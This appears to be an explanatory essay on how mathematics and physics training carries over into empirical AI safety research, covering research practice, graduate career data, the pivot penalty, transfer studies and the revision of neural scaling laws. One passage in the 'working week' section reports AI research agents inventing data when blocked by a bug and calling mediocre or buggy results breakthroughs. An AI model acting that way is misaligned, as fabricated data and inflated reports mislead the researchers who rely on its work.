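# How mathematics and physics training transfers to empirical AI safety research

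## What mathematicians and physicists learn, and what AI safety experiments require

Empirical AI safety research tests claims about the risks and behaviour of AI systems by running experiments on models. Many of the people who do this work first trained in another field, often mathematics or theoretical physics. Transfer is the use in one field of knowledge or habits learned in another, and it is hard to say how much of it happens here. The models are mathematical objects, and some of the ideas behind them came from physics, but proving a theorem looks little like debugging an experiment on a language model. Judging any particular case requires a rough picture of the systems, what researchers do in a typical week, and what the degrees teach.

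### Networks, parameters and loss

Most leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network passes data through layers of simple units called neurons, each of which combines numbers from the previous layer and sends the result on. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Programmers don't write the rules that the network ends up following. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image model whose first layers come to detect edges and whose deeper layers come to detect faces.

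Training sets the parameters. It reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are. For a language model the basic task is to predict the next word of a text, and if the model gave probability p to the word that actually came next, the loss on that word is −log p. A certain and correct prediction costs 0, a probability of one half costs about 0.69, and one in a thousand costs about 6.9. The training program averages this over a batch of text, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the average, makes all those changes at once, and repeats. With w for the list of parameters, L(w) for the loss and η for the size of the step, the rule is

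w ← w − η ∇L(w)

where ∇L(w) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Engineers add refinements, but that is the core of it. The rule is short and completely known. What the trained parameters compute is mostly unknown, and this gap is where interpretability researchers work.

Physicists tend to picture the loss as a landscape, with one horizontal direction for each parameter and the loss as the height. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, compares it to the energy of a physical system made of billions of particles, and uses the comparison to address why training doesn't get stuck in a high valley, as a ball rolling down rugged hills can. At the bottom of a valley, the ground must rise in every direction. Suppose that at any flat spot, each direction is equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others. The chance of a true valley is then one in four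 with two directions and 2⁻ⁿ with n directions, which is practically zero for a billion. Almost every flat spot high in the landscape therefore has a way down. This is a gross simplification, since the directions in a real network are not independent, and Ganguli claims only that the intuition may play a key role in the explanation. But the argument is typical of how physicists reason, in that it discards nearly all the detail to see whether what remains is enough to give the answer.

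### The working week

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Evaluation researchers design tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do, mostly without examining its internals.

*How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) splits an interpretability project into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up. Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they expect to have a hypothesis from the start. A project may begin with a question as loose as what changes inside a language model when its developers train it to chat. The researcher runs many small experiments, plots the results in different ways and investigates whatever looks odd. The researcher only later arrives at a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, for instance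 that chat models store a summary of the user's request at the marker that ends the user's turn. Most of the work after that is disappointing, because hypotheses turn out to be wrong, experiments are inconclusive, and elegant methods perform worse than crude ones.

Speed matters a great deal in AI safety experiments. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez (2024), who works on language model experiments outside interpretability, roughly weights the qualities of a good collaborator. He gives 70% to getting ideas to work quickly, including 45 points for implementation speed, and 10% to high-level direction. He recommends starting with the quickest test: typing a few dozen messages to a model, then adding worked examples to the prompt, and only much later training a model. He says frequent experiments should take no more than about 16 hours, so that they can run overnight and the results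 are ready in the morning. He considers reading papers generally of low value compared with running one's own experiments, except at the start of a project or when the work is closely related.

For evaluation work, METR's *Research Assistant*, a job advertisement from a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, describes reading transcripts of AI agents at work and noting their concrete mistakes. Epoch AI's *Researcher, Evaluations* describes collecting realistic office tasks, writing the grading rules and running each new model through them. For a more senior post, METR wanted someone who can tell signal from noise, suspects a bug when a result looks off, and knows which code has to be good and which can be scrappy. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, required no formal background in *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025), but it did require experience of designing experiments,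 a habit of testing alternative explanations, and strong software engineering in Python. Advertisements describe the candidate an employer wishes for, so they are weak evidence about what the work rewards. Still, nearly all of these tasks require research engineering, which means writing and running the code, training jobs and data pipelines that experiments need, and none requires a proof.

That part of the job is changing quickly. *You and Your Research Agent* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes several months of using AI agents to run experiments, with the human's effort going into planning, supervising and checking. The agents erred towards optimism. Some invented data when a bug blocked them, and others called a mediocre score "meaningful signal" or mistook a bug that produced 100% accuracy for a breakthrough. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns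 to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in about 400,000 sessions with its own coding tool. People mostly decided what to do and the model mostly decided how to do it, and users who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction. Anthropic was studying its own product, and its sample covers coding in general, so the finding applies only loosely to safety research. If it does apply, Perez's 45 points for implementation speed probably overstate what a person's own coding speed is worth today. Suspicion of good results would matter more, as would research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth the time. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* already advises newcomers to make that shift in short projects.

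### What the degrees teach

The QAA's *Subject Benchmark Statement Mathematics, Statistics and Operational Research* (2023), the reference document for British degrees, describes mathematics as a subject that uses strict deduction to reach conclusions that follow with certainty from a set of assumptions. Students of pure mathematics learn to settle a definition before arguing about it, to prove claims, and to look for counterexamples. Looking for counterexamples is similar to looking for alternative explanations, which Apollo Research asks for.

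A single counterexample disproves a general mathematical claim, whereas one strange run of a model may be a bug, and a claim about models that holds 95% of the time can be well worth having. A proof is also certain only if its assumptions hold. A proof about networks with infinitely wide layers can be correct and still not show whether anything similar holds for the model a researcher is running. The order of learning differs too. QAA describes mathematics as cumulative, with strict prerequisites that can't be skipped. Someone who has absorbed that lesson may want to master the literature before working with a model, but Perez advises nearly the opposite.

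Theoretical physicists learn early to work with approximations. *Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026) distinguishes theories, which are compact general laws, from models, which are simplified systems in which physicists can work out what the laws imply. Almost no real problem has an exact solution, so much of a physicist's skill lies in knowing which details to ignore. The standard example is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and have lower energy when they align with their neighbours. It leaves out nearly everything about iron but still captures how a magnet loses its magnetism when heated. AI researchers similarly build toy models, which are deliberately small or simplified systems that a person can hope to understand fully.

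Theorists also learn to look for symmetries, which are changes that leave some property of a system the same, and this habit applies directly to neural networks. In a network whose neurons output either their summed input or zero, whichever is larger, doubling all the weights coming into one neuron and halving all the weights going out leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The same is true for any positive factor, so a continuous range of parameter settings gives the same behaviour, and the size of a single weight means little by itself. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning covered in a later section, deals with this general kind of redundancy.

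Estimation is a more basic skill and probably more useful from day to day. Nottingham Trent University expects its physics graduates to produce "order-of-magnitude or more precise solutions as appropriate". An evaluator who has 100,000 prompts to run, at two seconds per answer and ten requests at a time, can work out in her head that the job will take between five and six hours and can run overnight.

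Experimental physicists learn calibration, checking an instrument on something known before trusting it on something unknown, and error analysis, working out how far off a result could be. Smidt explains why particle physicists don't announce a discovery at three standard deviations, a level that chance alone reaches about 0.3% of the time. They wait for five because up to thirty million collisions occur in their detectors each second, so rare flukes turn up constantly. Likewise, an interpretability researcher who checks 10,000 neurons for a link to some concept should expect about thirty to pass the three-deviation test by luck. A physicist may or may not have the habit of accounting for this, since physics is many fields, as Smidt insists, and no one person does everything from instrument design to theory. A string theorist may well have less practice with error bars than an experimental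 psychologist.

Greenspan (2025), in *Is AI Physical?*, distinguishes physics that builds from observations up to laws from physics that derives consequences from first principles. The second approach needs an existing framework of theory and experiment. Greenspan places AI in an observational phase, in which researchers have found regularities and built some toy models but don't yet have a framework that supports derivation from first principles. Interpretability may be moving further towards observation. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes his team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering towards work that it can check on measurable proxy tasks. If Greenspan is right, experimental skills should currently be more useful than theoretical ones, which puts the many entrants who come from theory at a disadvantage.

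She is still hopeful. Physicists are comfortable with approximation and good at finding the quantities that matter at a given scale, and she thinks their mix of rigour and estimation suits AI research. But she also worries that theorists over-value simplicity, and that assumptions that are too clean may fail on messy web data and hidden engineering details. The tricks of physics may also work only within physics, because they rely on its established knowledge. A physicist who ignores friction in a pendulum knows roughly how much error this introduces, since generations of people have measured it. Smidt gives a modern example: materials scientists know that their standard method of calculation underestimates certain properties, and they discount those results accordingly. Nobody has comparable experience with dropping a component from a language model, so the same kind of simplification is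 much riskier there.

### What could transfer, and why success stories cannot show it

People who praise mathematical training may have different benefits in mind. Some mean specific mathematics, such as a theorem or technique that the result depends on. This kind of transfer is the easiest to check because one can point to the equation. For example, Ganguli describes how the physicist John Hopfield built a model of memory in 1982 from an analogy with magnetic systems, so the physics is part of the model itself.

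Others mean general habits, such as looking for counterexamples or estimating the uncertainty in every number. These are harder to attribute to training in mathematics or physics, since good biologists and economists have them too.

Of the skills that might transfer, the ability to learn a new subject fast is the vaguest and perhaps the most often claimed. *Aims and Outcomes*, one university's list of what its mathematics graduates should have gained, includes the skills to acquire further mathematical or statistical knowledge. That is a narrower claim than having the skills to learn Python or the judgement to read an agent's transcript.

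A list of the ten most admired researchers who came from physics would prove little about the value of physics training, because of a selection effect, a misleading pattern that arises when the people or projects we see are not a random sample. Able people choose mathematics and physics degrees, and universities select able applicants for them. The Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, a British professional body, unintentionally blurs selection with training in its *Response to the Wakeham Review of STEM Degree Provision and Graduate Employability*, which praises the "intellectual ability" and rigour that graduates "acquire". Graduates may have acquired the rigour during their degrees but had most of the ability before they started.

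The problem has a standard form. Let Y₁ be how well a person does in safety research with the training and Y₀ how well the same person would have done without it. The average gap between people who trained (T = 1) and people who did not (T = 0) splits in two:

E[Y₁ | T=1] − E[Y₀ | T=0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | T=1] + (E[Y₀ | T=1] − E[Y₀ | T=0])

The first term on the right is the benefit of the training to those who took it, and the bracket is the advantage they would have had without it. Success stories show, at best, the gap on the left-hand side, which could be large even if the training did nothing for them.

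The problem is worse because failed moves leave few papers. Twenty celebrated physicists in the field would be an impressive number if a hundred had tried to enter it, but not if two thousand had, and nobody keeps a register of those who tried. Particle physicists have a check on the same kind of bias that the record of people who changed field lacks. Their filters discard most collisions within microseconds, so they also store a small random sample of collisions that the filters did not select.

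A single biography helps even less. *Megan Kinniment*, a profile from the AI safety research training programme MATS, records that Kinniment studied physics, works on evaluations at METR and thinks reading transcripts is healthy. The profile doesn't connect the physics with the transcripts, and it would be a mistake to assume a connection.

We can still learn from a single case by asking which theorems, techniques or habits the researchers carried over, what they had to learn anew and how long that took, and whether the result needed their training. The last question is the hardest to answer, and the best evidence on it comes from comparison. If people without the background reached the same finding, or a simpler tool would have produced it, the training was at most a convenience. There is a real case for transfer when the argument fails without the borrowed mathematics.

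## Physicists in data science, and what studies of changing field find

A single case can show that a piece of mathematics mattered to a result, but finding out how often people who leave mathematics or physics do well elsewhere requires looking at large groups. Nobody has counted the physicists in AI safety research. But the American Institute of Physics (AIP) has surveyed new physics graduates for more than forty years, and many of them went into software and data science, where, as in AI safety research, people spend their days on code and messy data.

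### Where physics doctorates go

The traditional next step after a physics doctorate is a postdoc, a temporary research post usually at a university, but this path has become less dominant in the United States. *Physics Doctorates* (Mulvey and Pold, 2019) reports that 67% of new doctorates held postdocs in 2004, compared with 45% of the class of 2016. Most of the others take what the American Institute of Physics calls potentially permanent positions, meaning jobs with no end date. *Where do new PhDs work?* (Mulvey, 2020) reports that 44% of the classes of 2017 and 2018 took such jobs, and that 73% of that group worked in neither physics nor physics education. *The Employment Landscape for New Physics Degree Recipients* (Mulvey and Porter, 2021) found that physics, computer software, engineering and data science accounted for two-thirds of these potentially permanent jobs.

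The share in data science then grew quickly, from 13% in 2016–2020 to 21% in 2020–2022, while the share in software fell from 14% to 11%. These are AIP figures cited in a report by the Institute of Physics (IOP), the professional body for physicists in Britain and Ireland. IOP describes them as shares of doctoral graduates, but the AIP resource behind them covers only people in potentially permanent positions. If 44% of new doctorates were still taking such jobs, the combined 32% would be about 14% of everyone who finished a doctorate and stayed in the country. Some of the shift from software to data science may also be a change of label, since graduates name their own field and many jobs fit either one. The rise in the combined share, from 27% to 32%, is therefore more reliable than the jump in data science alone.

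AIP first asked directly about AI in its survey of the 2023–24 graduates, so there is no earlier year for comparison. According to APS News' *AIP report* (2025), almost one in five physics doctorates who entered the workforce in 2024 were working in AI development, compared with one in twelve of those who entered with a bachelor's degree. *AI Use Among Physics Degree Recipients* (Mulvey, 2025) had answers from 263 doctorates, so even if they were a random sample, the one-in-five figure would have a margin of error of nearly five percentage points either way. Working in AI development doesn't necessarily mean leaving physics. One respondent Mulvey quotes builds camera-based detection for self-driving cars, but another is a postdoc who builds large models to estimate the distances of galaxies.

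British physics graduates are fairly likely to go into computing, but they make up a small share of the AI workforce. About 22% of the physics and astronomy graduates of 2019 who were in work in 2020/21 had jobs in information and communication, compared with 15% of mathematics graduates and 6% of all graduates. Only 6% of the early-career AI workforce with a STEM degree came from the physical sciences, which include chemistry. Both can be true because physics is a small subject.

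IOP also consulted its own community in September and October 2024 and received 700 responses. Two-thirds of respondents had used AI, 16% said it was central to their current role, and 14% considered themselves expert in at least one AI-related technology. The report concludes that although physicists are familiar with machine learning in research, they "are users, not developers", and lack skills in software engineering. One in five new American doctorates develop AI, but they barely overlap with the group IOP consulted. IOP heard mostly from its members, 43% of them at a senior career stage, and people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to reply. For someone deciding whom to train, the American figure is more informative about recent doctorates, and the British findings about established physicists.

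Scientists who seek public money for their fields tend to make a bolder claim. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)*, Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues (2025) credit basic research funding and training with producing the American AI workforce. They may be partly right, but a count of where graduates went can't show that the training made them good at the work.

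### What they use when they get there

AIP's *Physics Doctorates* asked the classes of 2015 and 2016 which skills they used in their first jobs. Among those in permanent positions outside universities, the three most common scientific or technical skills were problem solving, programming, and design and development. People in computing used a narrower range of skills than people who had stayed in physics, and were less likely to use either basic or advanced physics. So they mostly stopped using the physics they had studied but kept using programming, which many physics students learn as a means to an end.

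These answers are self-reports from a minority of graduates. AIP got some information on 44% of the two classes, but a third of that came from former supervisors, so only about 29% of graduates described their own work. Almost anybody with a technical job would also tick "problem solving", though employers use the label too. Research by the Institute for Employment Studies found that employers regarded physics postgraduates as excellent problem solvers and often recruited them for that reason, but complained about their communication and their teamwork, which is the interpersonal skill AIP's respondents reported using most.

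Programming skor has helped physicists move into software, but it may distinguish them less from other applicants if AI tools take over more of the coding. By 2024 about 40% of new physics doctorates in work routinely used AI tools, and Mulvey found that the most common use was to write, debug or optimise code. The American Physical Society (APS) already lists other tasks as typical of a data scientist's work, including debugging other people's models, checking data quality and interviewing experts in the subject. IOP's *Physics in Demand* (2022) similarly concluded that physics skills offer some of their greatest value when combined with other skills.

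Most people who made the move seem content with it. In the classes of 2017 and 2018, 85% of those in permanent jobs thought a physics doctorate was an appropriate background for their work, although 20% felt underemployed. In the earlier classes, those who had gone into software were more likely to feel underemployed than those in physics or engineering, but reported the highest overall satisfaction. These figures cover only people who had found jobs. Mulvey also quotes a respondent who was still looking for work in data science, had few connections and felt unprepared to translate academic skills for companies.

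AIP's *First Job for Doctorate Physicists Tends to Set Course for Career* (2018) reports that physicists with doctorates rarely move between broad sectors after their first job. The physicists in data science are therefore mostly people who moved early, straight from a doctorate or a postdoc. The employment surveys offer little evidence about rarer, later moves, such as a professor of forty-five taking up interpretability.

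### The conversion programmes

During the 2010s several organisations ran programmes to help researchers move into data science. The best known was Insight Data Science, an American company that took people with doctorates, many of them in the sciences, for about seven weeks of full-time work. Fellows paid no tuition, had few formal classes, and spent most of their time building their own data product, which they then demonstrated to companies that were hiring. Science to Data Science (S2DS) ran a similar programme in Britain, where small teams of researchers spent about five weeks working on a problem supplied by a company.

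Seven weeks is too short to learn statistics or software engineering from scratch, so the organisers of these courses were betting that a scientist with a doctorate already had most of what an employer wanted and lacked some tools, a portfolio, the vocabulary of business and an introduction to employers. The frustrated respondent in the AIP survey lacked much the same things.

Insight advertised that all or nearly all of its fellows had found jobs in the field. This is weak evidence that the course worked, because the organisers interviewed a large number of applicants and chose people who could already program and talk about their work, whom employers also tend to pick. If, to use invented numbers, 95 of 100 fellows found a data job within six months and 80 would have found one without the course, then the course helped 15 people, but the advertised rate would still be 95%. Estimating how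 many would have found jobs anyway requires a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place, and neither programme is known to have published one.

AIP data offer a rough baseline. About 5% of recent physics PhDs were unemployed in the winter after graduation, and those with jobs had searched for a median of three months. Most weren't looking for data science jobs, so the comparison is loose, but a high placement rate was always likely among people hand-picked from this group. Placement rates also depend on who counts as having finished, how long the organisers wait before counting, and which jobs qualify. A company that is paid for placements has an incentive to define all three generously.

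The programmes are still decent evidence that employers in a booming market were willing to hire scientists after a few weeks of preparation. Their placement rates don't show whether those scientists then did better work than computer science graduates would have done.

### The pivot penalty

Researchers publish their work, so it's possible to examine its quality after they change fields. *The pivot penalty in research*, by Hill and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), used about 26 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2020 and about 1.7 million American patents to study how the impact of a piece of work varies with its distance from its authors' previous work.

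They measured distance by the references. Take the journals that a researcher cited in recent papers and write down how often each one appears, as a long list of numbers a. Do the same for the new paper and call that list b. The size of the pivot is

φ = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up, and |a| is the length of the list treated as an arrow. If the new paper draws on the same journals in the same proportions, φ is 0. If it shares no journals with the earlier work, φ is 1. For patents, technology classes take the place of journals.

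A simplified example with only two journals, one for physics and one for machine learning, shows how the measure behaves. A physicist whose recent references were 80% physics and 20% machine learning writes a new paper whose references are 10% physics and 90% machine learning. The pivot is about 0.65. If half of the new paper's references were to physics, the pivot would be only about 0.14. Someone who brings physics techniques along and cites them therefore counts as having moved less far than someone who starts afresh. This is rather convenient for studying transfer, since the measure partly tracks how much of the old field the new work uses.

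Hill and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. About 7% of the papers with the smallest pivots reached that level, compared with about 2% of those with the largest. This steep decline appears in nearly every field and has grown over the five decades, and patents show a penalty too.

Work in the top 5% becomes rarer the further researchers move from their previous field. This counts against the idea that larger moves produce more major successes as well as more failures.

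A more serious worry is that researchers who make large moves differ from those who stay. They may have been less productive, or their old line of work may have stopped yielding results. Hill and colleagues found the penalty across career stages, levels of productivity, and kinds of collaboration and funding, and also when they compared papers by the same researcher. They then looked at moves that researchers hadn't simply chosen. When a journal retracts a paper, scientists who had built on it may have to change direction. Those scientists moved further from their earlier work after the retraction, and their impact fell.

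The COVID-19 pandemic instead drew scientists towards an urgent topic, and is probably the best parallel to AI safety. The disease was new, so no one had spent a career studying it, and papers about it were heavily cited. Even so, among the scientists who took it up, those whose earlier work was further from the topic did worse than those whose work was close to it. Virologists, for example, already had relevant skills, which gave them a large advantage over physicists who fitted curves to case counts. This suggests that background also matters in AI safety, even though the field is so young that people sometimes call everyone in it a beginner.

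Work far from a researcher's earlier field may do worse partly because readers in the new field don't know the newcomer and cite the work less than it deserves. But large pivots also went with lower rates of publication and, for patents, less market impact, which is hard to explain by unfamiliar names alone. Hill and colleagues also found that people who moved far made less use of the combinations of earlier work that were standard in their new area. That looks like a lack of knowledge, which a newcomer can remedy.

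The study has several gaps for someone considering a move into AI safety. It covers only papers and patents, so it leaves out a physicist who tried interpretability for a year and published nothing. Including such people would make the penalty larger. Much AI safety work appears as blog posts, code or company reports, which the databases may miss, and citations are only a rough guide to whether a result is right. The headline curve compares each paper with what came shortly before it, so it doesn't show how long a newcomer stays behind. Someone who publishes two mediocre papers and then ten good ones may have made an excellent decision. The penalty also doesn't measure what a field gains from newcomers overall, because the average paper by people who moved far can do badly while a handful introduce a method that becomes widely used.

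### Whether the training changes how people reason

Defenders of mathematics have claimed since Plato that it trains the mind in general. Psychologists call this the theory of formal discipline, and for much of the twentieth century they mostly rejected it. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett reopened the question in 1988 with a study of graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. They compared first-year with third-year students, and also tested some students twice, at the start of graduate school and two years later.

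Their tests covered statistical reasoning, badly controlled comparisons and the logic of "if" statements, in both scientific and everyday settings. In one question, students had to explain why the leading batter typically has an average of about .450 after two weeks of the baseball season, though nobody has ever finished a season that high. The statistical answer is that averages over fewer attempts tend to be more extreme. Over two years the psychology students improved by roughly 70% on statistical and methodological questions, and the medical students also improved substantially. Students of law, medicine and psychology all got better at the logic of "if" statements, while the chemistry students didn't improve on any of the tests.

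Lehman and colleagues suggested that people learn the rules they have to use in their discipline. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with variable people and confounded comparisons, whereas a chemist in a laboratory can usually hold other variables constant. No physicists or mathematicians took part, but chemistry was the closest field to theirs, so the chemists' results should worry a theorist who takes a scientific doctorate as proof of sound judgement about noisy data. The groups were small and came from selective universities, and the chemists may have had less room to improve on some questions. Still, retesting the same students avoids much of the selection problem, because each student is compared with their own earlier performance.

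In a 1990 study, Lehman and Nisbett followed undergraduates and found results more favorable to the sciences. Natural science students improved greatly at conditional logic, and those who had taken more mathematics courses improved more. Social science students again gained the most in statistical and methodological reasoning.

In a 2013 study, Attridge and Inglis tested students in England at the start and end of their first year of A-levels, the specialised courses students take from sixteen to eighteen. They compared students who had chosen mathematics with students who had chosen English literature, and about eighty completed both rounds. The students were given abstract rules such as "if the letter is A, then the number is 3", and had to judge which conclusions follow. Under this rule, if the letter is A, the number must be 3, and if the number isn't 3, the letter can't be A. But a 3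 doesn't prove that the letter is A, and a letter other than A doesn't determine whether the number is 3.

The mathematics students changed more than the literature students, although nobody had taught them conditional logic. They became better at rejecting the two faulty conclusions, but they moved towards what psychologists call the defective conditional rather than full textbook logic. Someone who reasons this way treats the rule as irrelevant whenever the "if" part is false, and so also tends to miss the valid step from "not 3" to "not A". The shift makes some sense, since school mathematics mostly starts from an assumption and works forwards.

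That missing step is the important one in experimental work. If a component of a network produces a behaviour, removing it should change the output. If the output doesn't change, the explanation is wrong, or at least incomplete. A year of school mathematics is much less training than a doctorate, and mathematicians who spend years on proofs by contradiction have surely practised this backward step. But the study is a good reason not to assume that mathematical training must improve the particular kind of reasoning one wants. It also wasn't randomised. The students chose their subjects, and those who chose mathematics may have developed this way anyway.

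Knowledge can transfer more readily from mathematics to physics than the other way round. In 1989 Bassok and Holyoak taught some students about arithmetic progressions in algebra, which are sequences that grow by a constant amount, and taught others about motion with constant acceleration in physics. The two topics use essentially the same equations. Students who had learnt the algebra usually recognised that it applied to the physics problems, but those who had learnt the physics almost never applied it to the algebra. The likely reason is that the algebra students had learnt the structure on its own, while the physics students had learnt it in terms of speeds and distances. It is uncertain whether this holds for adults with far more practice. If it does, it gives mathematicians an advantage in recognising familiar structures in unfamiliar material, and suggests that physicists do better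 when they have understood a technique apart from its original use.

Reviews of far transfer (transfer between tasks that have little in common on the surface) are mostly discouraging. Sala and Gobet argued in 2017 that chess, music and memory training produce little or no general benefit when the comparison group also does something engaging. In 2019, Sala and colleagues combined many earlier reviews and found that the far-transfer effect was about zero after they allowed for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results. People did improve at what they practised and at similar tasks.

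Those programmes typically last weeks or months, while a degree lasts years, and the evidence on long education is more favourable. In 2018, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob pooled 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants and estimated that each extra year of education raises intelligence test scores by one to five points. Several of the studies relied on changes in the school-leaving age, which affect people regardless of ability, so selection can't easily explain the result. But the studies compare more schooling with less, not physics with history, and it would be a stretch to assume the gain extends to the sixth year of a doctorate.

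### What to expect of a newcomer

A theoretical physicist who wants to work on interpretability after a doctorate will probably find programming of more immediate use than physics. The employment figures suggest that finding technical work of some kind won't be the main obstacle. The physicist's first few papers, though, will probably be less influential than those of equally able people from nearby fields. On the figures from Hill and colleagues, about two in a hundred papers far from a researcher's earlier work would have high impact, compared with about seven in a hundred close to it. These are averages over all of science and can't predict one person's career, but anyone who argues that a particular physicist will do better should give a specific reason, such as a technique that the new problem needs.

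The psychology research suggests that a newcomer's training has a fair chance of transferring when a safety problem has the same mathematical structure as one they already know, and a better chance if they learnt that structure in the abstract. It is much less safe to assume that newcomers have good statistical judgement about uncontrolled comparisons, particularly if they trained in theory. A mathematician who joins an evaluation team might spot a flaw in a definition on the first day, but need some months, and perhaps help from a colleague from psychology, before spotting a confounded experiment as quickly.

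## Neural scaling laws and their correction

A neural scaling law is a formula for how a model's loss falls as its developers add parameters, training data or compute (the total arithmetic used in training). In 2020, a group at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published scaling laws for language models that resembled work in physics. Developers used them to decide how large to make their models. Two years later, a group at DeepMind found that the resulting model sizes were wrong, and researchers have since traced most of the error to a few experimental choices.

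### The first power laws

Nearly all scaling laws are power laws. If error falls as x⁻ᵃ, each doubling of x multiplies the error by the same factor, 2⁻ᵃ, and a plot of error against x on logarithmic axes is a straight line. The exponent a determines how much x must grow to reduce the error by a given factor. If x is the amount of data, halving the error takes four times the data when a is 0.5 and about 20,000 times when a is 0.07.

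In the early 1990s, theorists used statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of large systems from their many small parts, to predict that a model's error would fall as a power law in the number of training examples, with an exponent of 0.5, 1 or 2. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu tested this in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large amounts of data, using roughly 50 years of processor time. They found power laws in all four areas, as predicted, but with exponents of only 0.07 to 0.35. Better network designs lowered the error without changing the exponent.

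*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) objected that such results couldn't be used to predict a particular model's performance, and offered a formula that predicts error from both model size and dataset size. Researchers were therefore already fitting power laws to neural networks before 2020.

### The 2020 laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Their datasets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of tokens, and N_c and D_c for fitted constants, they found

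L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076 when only model size limits the loss

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095 when only data limits it

Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The shape of the network, such as its depth and width, hardly mattered.

A theoretical physicist would recognise the paper's reasoning, though the paper lists only its authors' employers and doesn't establish who trained in physics. To find one formula for the loss in terms of both N and D, the group started from conditions that it had to meet. A change of vocabulary should only multiply the loss by a constant. With unlimited data the formula should reduce to the law for N alone, and with an unlimited model to the law for D alone. They also wanted to be able to write it as a series in powers of 1/D, a condition they said was more speculative. They compared the result to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure,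 volume and temperature without describing its molecules.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model must train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd at first, because their loss falls faster with data than with parameters. Their formula for unfinished training explains the result. The part of the loss due to too few training steps falls as the number of steps to the power −0.76, while the part due to too few parameters falls only as the number of parameters to the power −0.077. A fairly short run removes most of the first part, so extra compute lowers the loss more when it is used to train a larger model. Kaplan and colleagues concluded, "Big models may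 be more important than big data." OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked the same question with more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. In their most direct method, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. A model that is too small can't represent enough, and one that is too large is trained on too little text, so loss is lowest at an intermediate size. This best size grew with compute C as C^0.49. A second method, which picked the best model at each point along the training curves, gave an exponent of 0.50.

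The third method fitted a formula to all the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For a compute budget C, substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative of the loss with respect to N to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β at the best model size. N^α therefore grows in proportion to D^β. Since ND is proportional to C, the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The exponent is one half if α and β are equal, and the group's fit gave 0.46.

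The difference between 0.73 and 0.50 is large in practice. With a hundred times more compute, the 2020 law implies a model about 29 times larger and 3.5 times more data, while the 2022 law implies a tenfold increase in both model size and data. With a million times more compute, the recommended model sizes differ by a factor of 24.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. They acknowledged that this was only one pair of models at that scale, but a successful prediction is better evidence than a close fit to existing data.

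They also suggested a sensible explanation for why the earlier exponent was too high, though later experiments showed that it was mostly wrong. Developers usually shrink the learning rate, the step size η in the training rule, towards the end of a run, which gives the loss a final drop. Kaplan and colleagues had planned a single long schedule for all their models and read off losses partway through, so short runs would look worse than they should because they never got the final drop.

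### Where the exponent went wrong

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and then removed the suspected faults one at a time, using over 900 training runs on two web-text datasets. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before a correction for batch size lowered it to 0.73.

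| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 experiments | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay, and tune the optimiser for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Because the percentage error shrank with scale, it changed the slope of the line on logarithmic axes, and therefore the exponent. A constant percentage error would only have shifted the line.

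In a simplified example, suppose the best model size grows 100-fold while compute grows 10,000-fold, so the exponent is 2/4, or 0.5. If a researcher leaves out nine-tenths of the parameters at the small end only, the compute estimate there also falls by nine-tenths, because compute is calculated as 6ND. Size then appears to grow 1,000-fold and compute 100,000-fold, which raises the exponent to 3/5, or 0.6.

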